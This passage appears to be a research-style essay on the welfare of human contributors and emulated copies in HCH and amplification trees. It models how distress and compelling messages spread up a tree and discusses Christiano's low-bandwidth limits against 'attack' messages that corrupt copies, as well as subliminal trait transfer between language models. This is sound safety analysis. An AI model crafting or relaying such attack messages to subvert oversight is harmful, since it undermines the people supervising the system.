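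Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating moderators between types of content and making breaks compulsory. Compulsory breaks may help because people don't always feel free to take voluntary ones. In the earlier survey, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. In one study that Savio and colleagues cite, experienced moderators felt more stressed after looking at cute or awe-inspiring pictures between tasks, so it may be better to let people choose what to do in their breaks.

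### Several contributors instead of one

Dividing the work among several people reduces each person's share quickly.

| Contributors | Answers each | Working time each | Grave questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 313 days | 500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 31 days | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 days | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 hours | 0 or 1 for most |

The total is 500 exposures in every row. Dividing the grave questions among more people reduces the total distress if each question makes the next one harder to bear, but increases it if people get used to them, for the same reason that resetting the copies can. Even then, it may be fairer for a hundred people each to be distressed briefly than for one person to be distressed for a long time.

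Having more contributors also makes it harder to know whom to trust. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to find even 100 people trustworthy enough to put in the tree. The model would also learn a mixture of people, not just moods, unless the operator labeled each answer with its author and had the model imitate one person at a time. The model would then have few examples from each person.

People who work in a group can also support each other. In the first moderator survey, people with supportive colleagues and people who heard that their work was useful were less distressed. Once Spence and colleagues took these factors and feelings about breaks into account, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. Distressed people may have withdrawn from their colleagues, so the support didn't necessarily cause the difference. A single original human would have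 no colleague doing the same job. If the questions were secret, as questions about how to cause a catastrophe might well be, the person couldn't discuss them with a partner or friend either.

Pendse and colleagues suggest regular meetings in which red-teamers talk about how the work felt. Contributors to a tree could do the same, but their answers may become more alike if they also discuss the questions. An operator who wants independent opinions could ask them to answer first and talk afterwards.

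Professional help is a less certain safeguard. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, people who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. An original human might worry about it more than most, because the operator has an interest in their state of mind. An outside therapist who doesn't report to the operator would be a better choice.

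### Screening and the right to stop

An operator could screen for contributors who are unlikely to become distressed, as the moderators' employer did in the study by Savio and colleagues. That study had no comparison group, so how much the screening helped is unknown. Screening would also affect the tree's answers, since copies of unusually resilient people might underestimate how badly others would cope with a disaster.

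Even with good screening, some people will want to stop. Letting them is the most important protection, but it is hard to guarantee when the project depends on one person. If the only original human quits after 6,000 answers, the operator has nobody to supply examples for the later rounds. The person knows this and may carry on out of duty. Quitting may also feel irresponsible if they think the work could prevent a catastrophe. If one of ten contributors quit, the other nine could take over with about 11 per cent more work each.

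The right to stop does little to protect someone who would lose their income by stopping. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support organisers choose to provide. A contract could promise full pay for the agreed period whether or not the person finishes, and let them skip any question without giving a reason. The operator would then have gaps in the data, which would tend to be on the questions people find hardest to face.

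### Throwing away answers written in distress

An operator could discard any answer the person wrote while badly upset, to keep their worst days out of the model. This might protect the copies, but it doesn't protect the person, who has already had the bad day and may feel that they suffered for nothing. If their pay depends on how many answers the operator accepts, they will have a reason to hide their distress.

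Discarding answers can also make the record less representative. Suppose ten contributors each answer 50 grave questions, and five of them are easily upset while the other five rarely are. If the operator discards 30 answers from each person in the first group and 5 from each in the second, 100 answers remain from the first group and 225 from the second. The second group then supplies 69 per cent of the grave answers instead of half, so the model will learn to think about death and catastrophe mostly from people who aren't much troubled by them.

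*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* accepts that researchers may remove people who provide poor data, as long as this doesn't create too much bias. Distress makes that condition hard to meet, because it isn't always a sign of a poor answer. Someone who vividly imagines the deaths in a pandemic may be upset because they have noticed a harm that a calmer person overlooked. Even with a single contributor, filtering out distressed answers would keep the answers to the questions that bothered them least, so the model might get many examples about the death of the sun and very few about the death of a child.

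The operator could keep the answer and ask the person to look at it again a few days later. If they still agree with it when calm, the operator has little reason to discard it. If they change it, the two versions show how distress affected their judgement, and the model can learn from the second. In the example with ten contributors, reviewing all 175 otherwise discarded answers would raise the number of exposures from 500 to 675. If someone does not want to return to a question, the operator could keep the original answer and label it as written while the person was upset.

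## Distress passed on in notes and sub-answers

Resetting a copy restores its mind but doesn't erase what it wrote. If a copy becomes frightened before it replies, the fear ends with its session, but the reply still goes to the copy that requested it. That copy began in the same calm start state and now has to read what the frightened copy wrote. A tree of copies could pass distress along this way for as long as it runs, even though no copy lasts longer than a day.

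### Routes from one session to the next

Most text in a tree travels upwards as sub-answers. A copy near the bottom works out how quickly a virus would fill the hospitals, the copy above combines that with nine other answers, and a copy a few levels higher reads about the end of civilisation. Text also travels downwards, since every copy below the top reads a question that another copy wrote. A helper asked "How many hospital beds are there in France?" has nothing to worry about, but one asked "Is there any hope of treating even half the patients?" can tell how the asker feels.

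Notes for a successor pass distress on more directly. In the line of workers that Ought describes, each worker starts from the last one's partial answer, so any despair in it affects the whole session. Workspaces that stay open after the reply can spread distress further. When a worker changes a reply, the system marks the workspace above as stale and has another worker revisit it. One edit made in alarm can therefore bring in new readers level by level, although a calmer rewrite would spread the same way. A cache can also add readers, because every copy that later asks the same question gets the stored answer, even if its author wrote it in panic.

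Strong HCH lets distress spread most widely, because its copies can message each other directly and share a memory. A gloomy entry in that memory may reach thousands of copies that have no other connection with its author. If copies are resumable, distress can spread without being described in text, since a copy can send others a reference to a helper that is already afraid. Anyone who notices can go back to the reference from before the upsetting message and ask the question differently.

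### Bad news, a frightened tone and a plea to pass it on

A copy that has studied an engineered virus might send up any of these invented answers:

- "About 40 per cent of infected people would die."
- "About 40 per cent would die, and I can't see the point of doing these estimates any more."
- "About 40 per cent would die. Whoever asked the original question must hear this before anything else, so pass it on."

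The bare figure is a distressing conclusion. It may upset the reader, but the operator asked for it, and a copy that left it out would be doing its job badly. The remark about the point of the estimates adds a distressed tone, from which the reader can learn a lot about the author but very little about the virus. The demand that the top copy hear the news is an appeal to pass the message on. Even a calm appeal can be dangerous, because readers who obey it may stop asking whether the message is worth passing on.

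An operator would probably want to keep the conclusions, remove the tone and have somebody check the appeals. This is difficult because tone sometimes carries information. If a usually steady person writes that a result scares them, the copy above learns that they took it seriously and may check the result more carefully. Appeals can also be justified, since a copy on the bottom level might discover a danger that nobody above it had thought to ask about.

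### Progress and despair use the same channel

A tree of short sessions can stand in for one person thinking for centuries only if the copies write down their progress for each other. But a person who thought for that long might come to despair, and the copies' notes to each other would include the reasons.

If copies can tell each other enough to reach a long-lived thinker's conclusions, they can also tell each other why that thinker gave up hope. If the designer restricts these messages enough to keep despair from spreading, the copies will also lose much of the understanding they would have passed on, and each will again have to learn subjects like calculus in a day.

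Text carries reasons much better than moods, which makes the dilemma less severe. A long-lived thinker's despair would consist partly of arguments, which can be written down, and partly of things the reset removes, like years of bad sleep and a habit of expecting the worst. However, a copy gets the arguments much faster. Someone who took a century to decide that human life has no purpose had that time to get used to the idea, while a copy may read it in the first paragraph of its workspace.

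In an online discussion of HCH, one participant raised a similar problem, asking whether a tree might have "attractors", meaning kinds of text that lead their readers to write more text of the same kind. Very sad text was a hypothetical example. The participant thought the strongest attractors would look like greatly exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. A bizarre string of words that brainwashes its reader would stop working after one copying mistake, but a sad reader can repair a sad message by filling in whatever is missing.

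Another participant replied that human researchers would get stuck in any bad pattern that a reliable imitation of them would get stuck in. People do inherit gloomy writing from one another, and most readers of Schopenhauer recover. But his readers have many different temperaments, and somebody usually finds him funny or wrong. In a tree of copies, every reader has the author's temperament, so a reader probably can't answer an argument that the author couldn't.

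### Whether a conclusion can travel without the feeling

Rewriting an answer in neutral words removes its tone, but the reader may still find the facts frightening for the same reasons the writer did. An operator with emulated copies could measure how much the tone and the facts each contribute. One group of copies would get the question with no earlier text, another would also get a calm rewrite of the earlier answer, and a third would get the original answer instead. Suppose their average distress is 3, 5 and 6 out of 10 (invented scores). The original answer then adds 3 points, 2 from the facts and 1 from the tone, so removing the tone completely would still leave two-thirds of the added distress.

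Reading a conclusion might well do less harm than reaching it. A copy who estimates a death rate may spend an hour picturing hospital wards, while the copy who asked for the estimate sees "40 per cent" and multiplies it by another number. If the copy who asked has written a program to combine the sub-answers, the figure can go straight into the program, and a person reads only the final result.

Neutral rewording works for quantities but not for judgements. "A life like this is not worth continuing" has no neutral version that means the same thing, and a reader who shares the writer's values and accepts the judgement will probably feel some of what the writer felt. It is therefore hardest to separate the answer from the distress in the questions about meaning that people might most want a wise tree of copies to answer.

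### How much text changes its reader

The largest experiment on whether gloomy text makes its readers write gloomily found almost no effect. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) spent a week showing some Facebook users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones, with 689,003 users in total. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but only by about one word in a thousand. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations, less than a twentieth of the difference Hu and colleagues found between people who wrote about death and people who wrote about groceries.

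Kramer and colleagues counted emotional words in users' posts rather than asking users how they felt. That measure is useful for a tree of copies, because distress spreads through text only if readers write distressing text in turn. But a Facebook user can scroll past a sad post about somebody else's life, while a copy has to study and use its sub-answers and may have nothing cheerful to read between them.

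People who transcribe or code testimony about trauma are a better comparison because they have to attend to every line. Kiyimba and O'Reilly (2016), in *The risk of secondary traumatic stress in the qualitative transcription process*, warn that typing up such interviews can harm the transcriber. But transcribers also hear the speaker's voice and may replay a painful passage several times. A researcher who reads the finished transcript and labels its themes is more like a copy, except that the researcher remembers earlier transcripts.

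Language models respond strongly to the text in their context. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 at the start, 67.8 after it had read accounts of traumatic events, and 44.4 when relaxation exercises followed the accounts. These scores suggest that adding calming text only partly offsets upsetting text already in the context, though they don't show that GPT-4 felt anything, and it is now an old model. An operator who wants a model to sound calm may do better to remove the upsetting text than to add a soothing note after it.

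A model may pick up distress from the text it trains on even after the visible signs have been removed. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model's preference for owls increased, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on the two models starting from the same, or nearly the same, base model. In iterated amplification, each round's model trains on answers that the last round's model helped to produce, and the two may well share a base. The experiment concerned preferences and harmful behaviour, so we can only guess whether distress would spread in the same way.

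### How far distress climbs

A small model shows when distressing text remains rare and when it takes over a tree. Let r(k) be the chance that a copy k levels above the bottom returns distressing text. Each copy has a chance e of writing such text on its own account. If at least one of its b sub-answers is distressing, it has a chance t of relaying the distress. Copies on the bottom level have no sub-answers, so r(0) = e, and for every level above that

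r(k+1) = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − t[1 − (1 − r(k))ᵇ])

The innermost part, (1 − r(k))ᵇ, is the chance that all b sub-answers are calm. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is distressing, and multiplying by t gives the chance that the copy relays that distress. The copy returns calm text only if it neither relays distress nor originates any. Subtracting the chance of that from 1 gives the chance that the copy returns distressing text.

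With the invented values e = 0.001, b = 10 and t = 0.3, the chance that at least one of ten bottom-level answers is distressing is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.01. The copy above relays distress three times in ten, which gives 0.003, and adding its own 0.001 brings r(1) to about 0.004. The table continues this calculation to the top of the ten-level tree for three values of t.

| Levels above the bottom | t = 0.05 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 |
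|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.39% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 0.20% | 0.66% | 26% |
| 9 (the top) | 0.20% | 0.88% | 29% |

When t is 0.05, the share of distressing text stays near 0.2 per cent, however tall the tree is. When t is 0.3, the top answer is distressing almost 150 times as often as when t is 0.05.

The change comes at bt = 1, which here means t = 0.1. While r is small, the chance that at least one of b sub-answers is distressing is roughly b times r, so the formula simplifies to

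r(k+1) ≈ e + bt · r(k)

This has the same form as the earlier equation for carry-over, with bt in place of c. Each answer goes to a single reader, so the number of distressing answers that copies relay always falls from one level to the next. But each level also has only a tenth as many copies as the level below. If copies relay more than one distressing answer in ten, the number of distressing answers falls more slowly than the number of copies, and the share of answers that are distressing grows. It stops growing only when nearly every copy has something distressing to read, and r then levels off close to t.

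A designer can get below the threshold by having each copy ask fewer sub-questions. With t at 0.3, three per copy would be few enough, since 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. But a tree that branches in threes needs about 20 levels to have a billion copies at the bottom, and copies in such a long chain would have to wait for each other. A single line of workers (b = 1) never crosses the threshold unless every worker relays everything. Even with t at 0.9, about 1 per cent of the line's notes would be distressing.

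Shared memory differs because many copies can read the same entry. If 200 copies read each distressing entry and 1% of them respond by writing another, each entry leads to two more on average.

The recursion is a better model of how a distressed tone or an appeal spreads than of how a distressing conclusion does. A copy should pass on bad news that is true and relevant, so t ought to be close to 1 in that case. An operator who saw alarming answers at the top of the tree would have to find out whether they came from contagion or accurate reporting.

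### When copies find the same things compelling

The formula assumes that the ten helpers become distressed independently, which is doubtful because they are copies of one person working on parts of the same question. If all ten always became distressed together, the chance of receiving at least one distressing answer would be r instead of nearly 10r. With t = 0.3, distressing text would then settle at only 0.14 per cent. But when it did appear, the copy above would have ten distressing answers and no calm one to compare them with, so it would probably relay the distress more often.

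It is more worrying if the chance of being passed on depends on the message. A value of 0.05 for t could mean that each copy relays one distressing message in twenty, roughly at random. A particular message from the bottom would then have a probability of 0.05⁹, about two in a trillion, of surviving nine relays. But the same value could also mean that one distressing message in twenty is of a kind that this person always passes on. In a tree of 1.1 billion copies with e = 0.001, about 1.1 million copies write something distressing, and about 55,000 of those messages would be of that kind. At least one is practically certain to reach the top, even though the average value of t is well below the threshold.

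John Wentworth made a general version of this argument in the exchange where he imagined his own copies refusing to work. He described a copy far down the tree that ignores its task and replies that the top-level asker urgently needs to know something, then gives an argument. If the message is compelling enough, copies pass it all the way up, whether or not it is correct. An enormous tree produces many such messages, and copies choose which to pass on, so any message that reaches the top has been selected over others a great many times for its ability to hold attention. Wentworth stressed that this can happen even if every copy means well and tries its best.

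Frightening messages would probably do well in such a contest, though he was not writing about distress. Someone who believes they have found a terrible danger feels obliged to tell people, and a reader who isn't sure may think it safer to pass the warning on than to suppress it. Over many levels, warnings could crowd out the duller sub-answers that put the danger in proportion.

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, doubted that experience with human organisations shows much about a tree of copies. In economic theory, many of the problems of large organisations come from people having different interests, whereas copies of one person want the same things. He asked why shared values and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough. Wentworth answered that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, even when they aren't competing with anyone, and that an answer with the contrary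 evidence left out will spread more easily. Wei Dai's objection is a strong reply to concerns about deliberate manipulation but a weaker one to concerns about fear, because two copies with identical values can frighten each other while both are trying to help.

Another participant suggested that HCH is vulnerable mainly because its copies rarely test anything, and proposed putting them in a laboratory. Wentworth agreed and said he would be a lot more optimistic if they could run experiments. Experiments would help with a warning about a virus, since somebody could check how fast the virus spreads. They wouldn't correct despair about meaning, because a copy can't find out by experiment whether its life has a purpose.

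The participants also discussed using a team instead of a single human, and devoting most of the tree's work to supervising the rest. Wentworth replied that the supervision would have to happen within the tree, which looked about as hard as the original problem. He expected copies of himself to watch for messages that spread too easily, but he wasn't confident that they would succeed, and he was much more pessimistic about copies of most other people.

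Christiano recognised the problem in *Universality and security amplification*. He wrote that a group of copies applies selection pressure to the patterns that spread through it, and that some of those patterns could become powerful and work against the group's purpose. He thought that making groups more reliable and harder to attack would probably solve this, but he said that the tools for analysing it were missing and that he found the subject complicated and confusing. The calculation with 55,000 irresistible messages gives some reason to be cautious about his optimism, since voting among copies can't stop a message that all of them want to pass on.

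### Summaries and pointers

An operator could have a separate copy summarise every sub-answer before the asker sees it. A good summary would leave out the despair but keep facts such as the death rate. In the invented example, if summaries reduced t from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance of distressing text at the top of the tree would fall from 29 per cent to about 6 per cent.

However, the summariser is another copy of the same person and has to read the original, so if every answer needs a summary, as many copies as before may read something upsetting. Striking claims are also more likely to survive summarising. A copy that must reduce two pages to two sentences may keep "40 per cent would die" and drop the paragraph explaining why the virus probably can't spread. A fixed form with separate spaces for the estimate, its uncertainty and the evidence against it would make this less likely, but it wouldn't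 suit open-ended questions such as the meaning of life.

Pointers let a copy handle text without reading it. In an example from Ought, the question "What is 300 * 5019?" reaches a helper with both numbers hidden behind pointers. The helper can ask someone else whether the first number equals 1 without learning what it is. Similarly, a copy could send a survivor's testimony, unread, to a helper who checks the dates in it.

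A copy usually has to open the pointer eventually, but it may not need to read everything. Ought describes a method called meta-execution, in which the tree breaks up the work that a single copy would have done in one session. A question becomes a data structure made of words, and each word a list of letters, so a copy can look at one small part and reason about what to do with it. Ought suggests that if seeing the whole would make a copy malfunction, the tree may be able to analyse it piece by piece. The tree could then process the sentence "all the children in the ward died" without any copy reading more than a word or two of it.

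This might prevent a great deal of distress, but it would take many sessions. The tree as a whole may also process the sentence correctly without any copy knowing what happened in the ward. The original human's judgement about dead children may then never be used, even though that judgement was the reason for using copies of a person.

### Limiting what a copy may read

Christiano proposed a stricter limit for security reasons. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) explains it by contrasting two kinds of overseer, the human in each session. A high-bandwidth overseer can read as much as the session allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set, including the answers to their sub-questions, and passes everything else along unread.

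The limit is meant to stop what Christiano calls attacks, messages that make a copy stop cooperating. Saunders suggests that these could include blackmail and misleading philosophical arguments. One corrupted copy could then try to corrupt others. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ possible inputs would contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between it would become unsafe. Saunders calculates that this range corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English.

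A 38-word limit would still let through plain bad news, such as "Everyone you have ever loved is going to die," which has nine words. It could keep out a long, ingenious argument for despair, which is probably the kind of message that most deserves to be called an attack.

Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person generating questions by various methods would come up with Q. The more likely a question is to come up, the simpler it is. He hopes that the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the questions that are too basic to split. The tree could then break every dangerous question into safe pieces. With distress, the order may be reversed, because "Is she dead?" is among the simplest questions anyone asks and can be more distressing than a page of philosophy.

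But that question is terrible only if the copy knows who "she" is, and a narrow channel would often hide this. Christiano gives the example of a helper who receives "when did [a] happen?" and can't tell whether the asker is studying the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. He calculates that if every question produces 16 sub-questions, a helper should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question led to its own. He wanted this loss of information so that the pieces would be simpler than the whole. It would also give copies less to dread or grieve over, because they often wouldn't know whose death a question was about.

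People can also test a finite set of inputs. Christiano estimated that one person generating a question every 30 seconds could try about 200,000 a year, and ten people about 2 million. A deliberate search might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a year's work by those ten people would equal 20 million to 2 billion random questions. The same search could look for distressing inputs, but the testers would have to notice how they felt as well as what they did. With emulated copies, an operator could try all 10⁸ inputs in sessions of 15 minutes each. This would take about 2,850 years of subjective time. If one input in a thousand caused serious distress, the test would distress 100,000 copies to protect the later ones.

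Restricting how much each copy can read makes the system much less capable. Christiano accepts that no copy would see the whole sentence it was helping to translate, so the translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hopes that large enough groups of these copies could still solve hard problems by learning to use outside information well. Saunders observes that a copy limited to a finite set of inputs could be replaced by a table listing its response to each one. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in such a table could solve a problem should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth copies could.

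People also know many things they can't put into words and use only when they see a whole problem. Saunders argues that a low-bandwidth tree would lose this knowledge, and that someone would have to work out explicitly how to answer hard philosophical questions before building it. This is a severe restriction for existential questions, because a designer who already had an explicit method for deciding what makes life worth living would have much less need to ask copies of a person.

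Saunders ended up more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work, though he thought high-bandwidth copies might still be useful for limited tasks over a limited time. An operator could try to combine the two by setting narrow limits on the branches that deal with death and catastrophe and giving full reading time to the copies working on hospital beds. But a question about hospital beds may turn into one about which patients to let die, and some copy would have to read it before the right limit could be chosen.

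## Adding up distress across many brief copies

Filters can make severe distress rare, but in a large tree even rare events happen thousands of times. The ten-level tree from the comments under paulfchristiano's post has 1.1 billion one-day sessions, or about 3.04 million years of thinking. If one session in 10,000 were severely distressing (an invented rate), there would be about 111,000 such sessions, which would take one person 304 years to live through in a row. But each copy has at most one of these sessions and remembers none of the others.

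Another commenter, Rafael Harth, described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human h and the time t that each copy has to think. Changing t can change the number of bad sessions without changing the amount of distress. If the operator cut sessions to 15 minutes and kept the total thinking time the same, the tree would need 96 times as many sessions. If the same share of sessions were severely distressing, there would be 10.7 million of them, but they would still add up to 304 years. Hours of distress are therefore a better measure than the number of distressed copies, provided it makes sense to add up hours from different minds.

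### Whether anyone is there to suffer

A full emulation is the strongest candidate for having feelings, because it reproduces how a person's brain works as well as what the person says. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) assumes for most of his argument that a powerful enough computer running the right program would have experiences. He also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which silicon chips gradually replace the neurons in Joe's brain. Each chip does exactly what the old neuron did, so Joe goes on saying that he sees bright red and yellow. If his experience were fading, he would be badly wrong about it, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, attentive person would not notice. *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, an essay on which computations deserve moral concern, uses the same argument, although its author disagrees with Chalmers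 about what consciousness is.

John Searle imagined a similar operation with a different result. The patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. If Searle is right that behaviour can fail to match experience in this way, an emulation might give a frightened answer without feeling fear, and a calm answer would not rule out distress.

A predictor only has to get the words right, so it may not need to reproduce a brain. People can predict that a friend will cry at a funeral without crying themselves. But to predict what someone will write after a whole day thinking about human extinction, a program may have to work through that person's thoughts in order, including the frightened ones. The more detail it needs, the closer it comes to an emulation, and nobody knows how much detail would make the fear real. If the system uses a lookup table instead,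 looking up an answer presumably feels like nothing, however anguished the answer is. Any suffering happened when somebody worked out the entries, and doesn't happen again each time the system uses one.

The figure of 304 years may not apply to a trained imitator, because the model needn't follow the steps of the tree. Even during amplification, when the process most resembles a tree of humans in boxes, the boxes contain AI assistants. After distillation, the model might produce in a few seconds an answer that would have taken the tree of people three million years of thinking. If the model has experiences, they come from the computation it performs, so we can't judge how bad they are by counting the sessions it replaces.

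Even if copies probably feel nothing, the expected amount of distress can be large. An operator who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the predictors in a tree can suffer should expect an average of about 5,600 severely distressing sessions. If the predictors are all alike, the actual number will be either zero or 111,000.

### Whether identical copies count separately

Bostrom's main question is whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no moral objection to it on that account. Bostrom finds this hard to believe, since torturing someone seems no less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost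 certainly exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain.

He adds an argument about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin even if it is really 2.7. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because accurate readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count only once, accurate readings are no longer more common, and our reading is much weaker evidence of the true temperature.

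The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece until the brains had changed places on an operating table. He argued that you never move across the table but still end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

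Copies with different questions are not exact duplicates, so most of the 111,000 bad days would count separately on either view. But if the emulations are deterministic, all 1.1 billion copies are identical until they start to read. If each spent its first minute dreading what the question will be, the total would be one minute of dread according to Unification, but about 2,100 years according to Duplication, seven times as much as the severe sessions contain.

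Narrow channels would make duplicates more common. If copies can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, at least 91 per cent of the sessions in a tree of 1.1 billion must repeat an earlier input, and these would add no new experience if Unification were true. This gives an operator little reason to stop worrying, because Bostrom's arguments against Unification are strong. Caching each answer would avoid the repeated sessions, so no one would have to decide whether they matter.

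On Bostrom's view, the amount of suffering also depends on how the hardware is wired. Suppose the operator runs every session on two separate computers to catch hardware faults. Each computer could respond to different inputs independently, so there are two streams of experience, and the number of severely distressing sessions doubles to 222,000. If an engineer instead doubles each tiny component and immediately rejoins the outputs, there is still only one stream, because the parts that work independently are too small to have experiences. Bostrom argues that partly separated circuits, or computers made of unreliable parts, could produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. The pain would feel the same, but there would be less of it. He uses this possibility against Chalmers, since the amount of Joe's experience could then shrink without any change for Joe to notice.

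The total also depends on how time is measured when copies run faster than people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts by the clock or how long it seems to last. At a thousand times human speed, the copies' 304 years of distress would take only about 111 days by the operator's clock. The longer figure seems more relevant, because a faster processor doesn't make what feels like a whole day of despair any easier for the copy.

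### Whether many small harms can outweigh a large one

Even if every copy's distress is real and separate, philosophers disagree about whether to add it up. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, should accept that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. He reasons that mild headaches for billions of people would surely be worse than a mildly sprained ankle for one person. Enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and similar steps lead up to mutilation and death. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C, so he concludes that some number of headaches must be worse than a death.

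Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion with an argument about risk. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them. Most people would rather run that risk than have a headache all day. One death is therefore better than five million day-long headaches.

The argument from sprains and headaches works only if its series of progressively milder harms eventually reaches a headache. On an invented scale where a headache ranks below 5, a series of harms starting 10, 7.5, 6.25 and 5.625 could keep getting milder forever without reaching one. This would be so even if enough people with each harm outweighed one person with the harm before it. Norcross can answer that he has named the stages, and that it is hard to identify one where the number of people suddenly stops mattering.

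Suppose that in the example tree, a severely distressing session counts as 10 units of distress and each remaining copy has faint unease worth 0.1. The severe sessions then total 1.1 million units, and the faint unease totals 111 million. By simple addition, an operator who could remove only one should, surprisingly, remove the unease and leave 111,000 copies in severe distress.

Some of that unease might be too slight for a copy to notice or report. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who wears a device with 1,001 settings and receives $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but at the top he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross argues that some of the steps must make a real difference, or the man would be as comfortable at the top as at the bottom.

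T. M. Scanlon rejects this way of adding up harms. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) quotes Scanlon's example of Jones, whose hand has been crushed in an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Jones is getting extremely painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has up to an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Bertram doubts that most people would agree, at least during a World Cup match.

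Scanlon's rule is to consider each person's objection separately. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, criticises it because it doesn't allow us to combine different people's claims. If rescuers can save only one of two groups, the rule might require them to give both groups an equal chance, even though this would save fewer lives. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that Scanlon's attempt to solve this problem fails, and proposes that numbers should count in some conflicts, such as between one life and several, but not between a life and many headaches.

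The table applies the three approaches to a tree, and asks in each case which outcome is worse.

| Outcomes compared | Add up everything | Never combine claims | Combine only comparable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111,000 severe days, or faint unease in all the other sessions | The unease | The severe days | The severe days |
| 111,000 severe days, or 100 equally severe days for other copies | The 111,000 | Neither | The 111,000 |
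| 111,000 copies with one severe day each, or one person with 304 severe years | Equally bad | The one person | The one person, if a day is too small to count against centuries |

Combining only comparable claims gives the most believable answers, but it doesn't settle how to treat moderate distress. The best moral defence of resets relies on refusing to combine claims. In the earlier example, one person has about 910 units of distress, while 1,000 reset copies have 1 unit each. Simple addition slightly favours using the single person, because the total is lower, but comparing individual burdens strongly favours using the copies.

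### How a bad day fits into a life

A day of despair may matter more or less depending on the life it belongs to. Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in contentment with one that has equally good and bad moments in the opposite order. He thinks most people would prefer the life that improves, so a life's value depends on its story as well as the sum of its moments. Ten unhappy years of marriage are simply a loss if they end in divorce, but they can be the foundation of later happiness if the couple work things out.

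A copy's bad day may therefore be worse than its length suggests. Velleman thinks that learning from a misfortune can redeem it, but a reset erases whatever the copy has learned, so at most somebody else can use its notes. The copy also remembers the original human's past. If those years are part of its own life, the day on which that life ends may also be its worst.

How much the day matters can also depend on when the copy's life began. *Well-Being*, an encyclopedia article, mentions Bramble's argument that we should assess only how well a whole life goes, not how well someone is doing at a particular time. If the copy's life includes 40 good years, a day of despair is less than one part in 14,000 of it, and the life as a whole is good. If the life began with the session, it was almost all despair. Another work called *Well-Being and Time* recommends subtracting the bad in a life from the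 good, and counts the life's story only when it affects the person's experience. On that view, the copy's day is as bad as it feels, whatever came before it.

Velleman thinks people have an interest in being well off at each moment as well as in having a good life, and that the second interest need not override the first. On this view, a copy's despair is bad for it at the time, even if its day as a whole makes an admirable story.

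Velleman's discussion of cows applies most directly to distress spread across many minds. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time, so it can't care whether it has a good week. He concludes that its good and bad moments don't add up to anything for it. A copy can think about its own past and future, so it can care about its hours as a whole. But nobody in the tree lives through two sessions, so by similar reasoning the 111,000 bad days don't add up to a worse life for anyone. They may still be a much greater wrong than one bad day. A farmer who hurts a thousand cows does more harm than one who hurts a single cow, even though no cow feels the others' pain.

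### Forgetting a painful operation

A defender of resets might say that distress hardly matters if nobody remembers it. Parfit (1984) tests this idea with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons*. A patient wakes up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but extremely painful operation. Patients must stay awake to help the surgeon, and afterwards a drug makes them forget the last few hours. The nurse can't remember whether this patient had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. In the patient's place, Parfit would hope to have had the ten-hour operation yesterday, and he expects most of us to agree.

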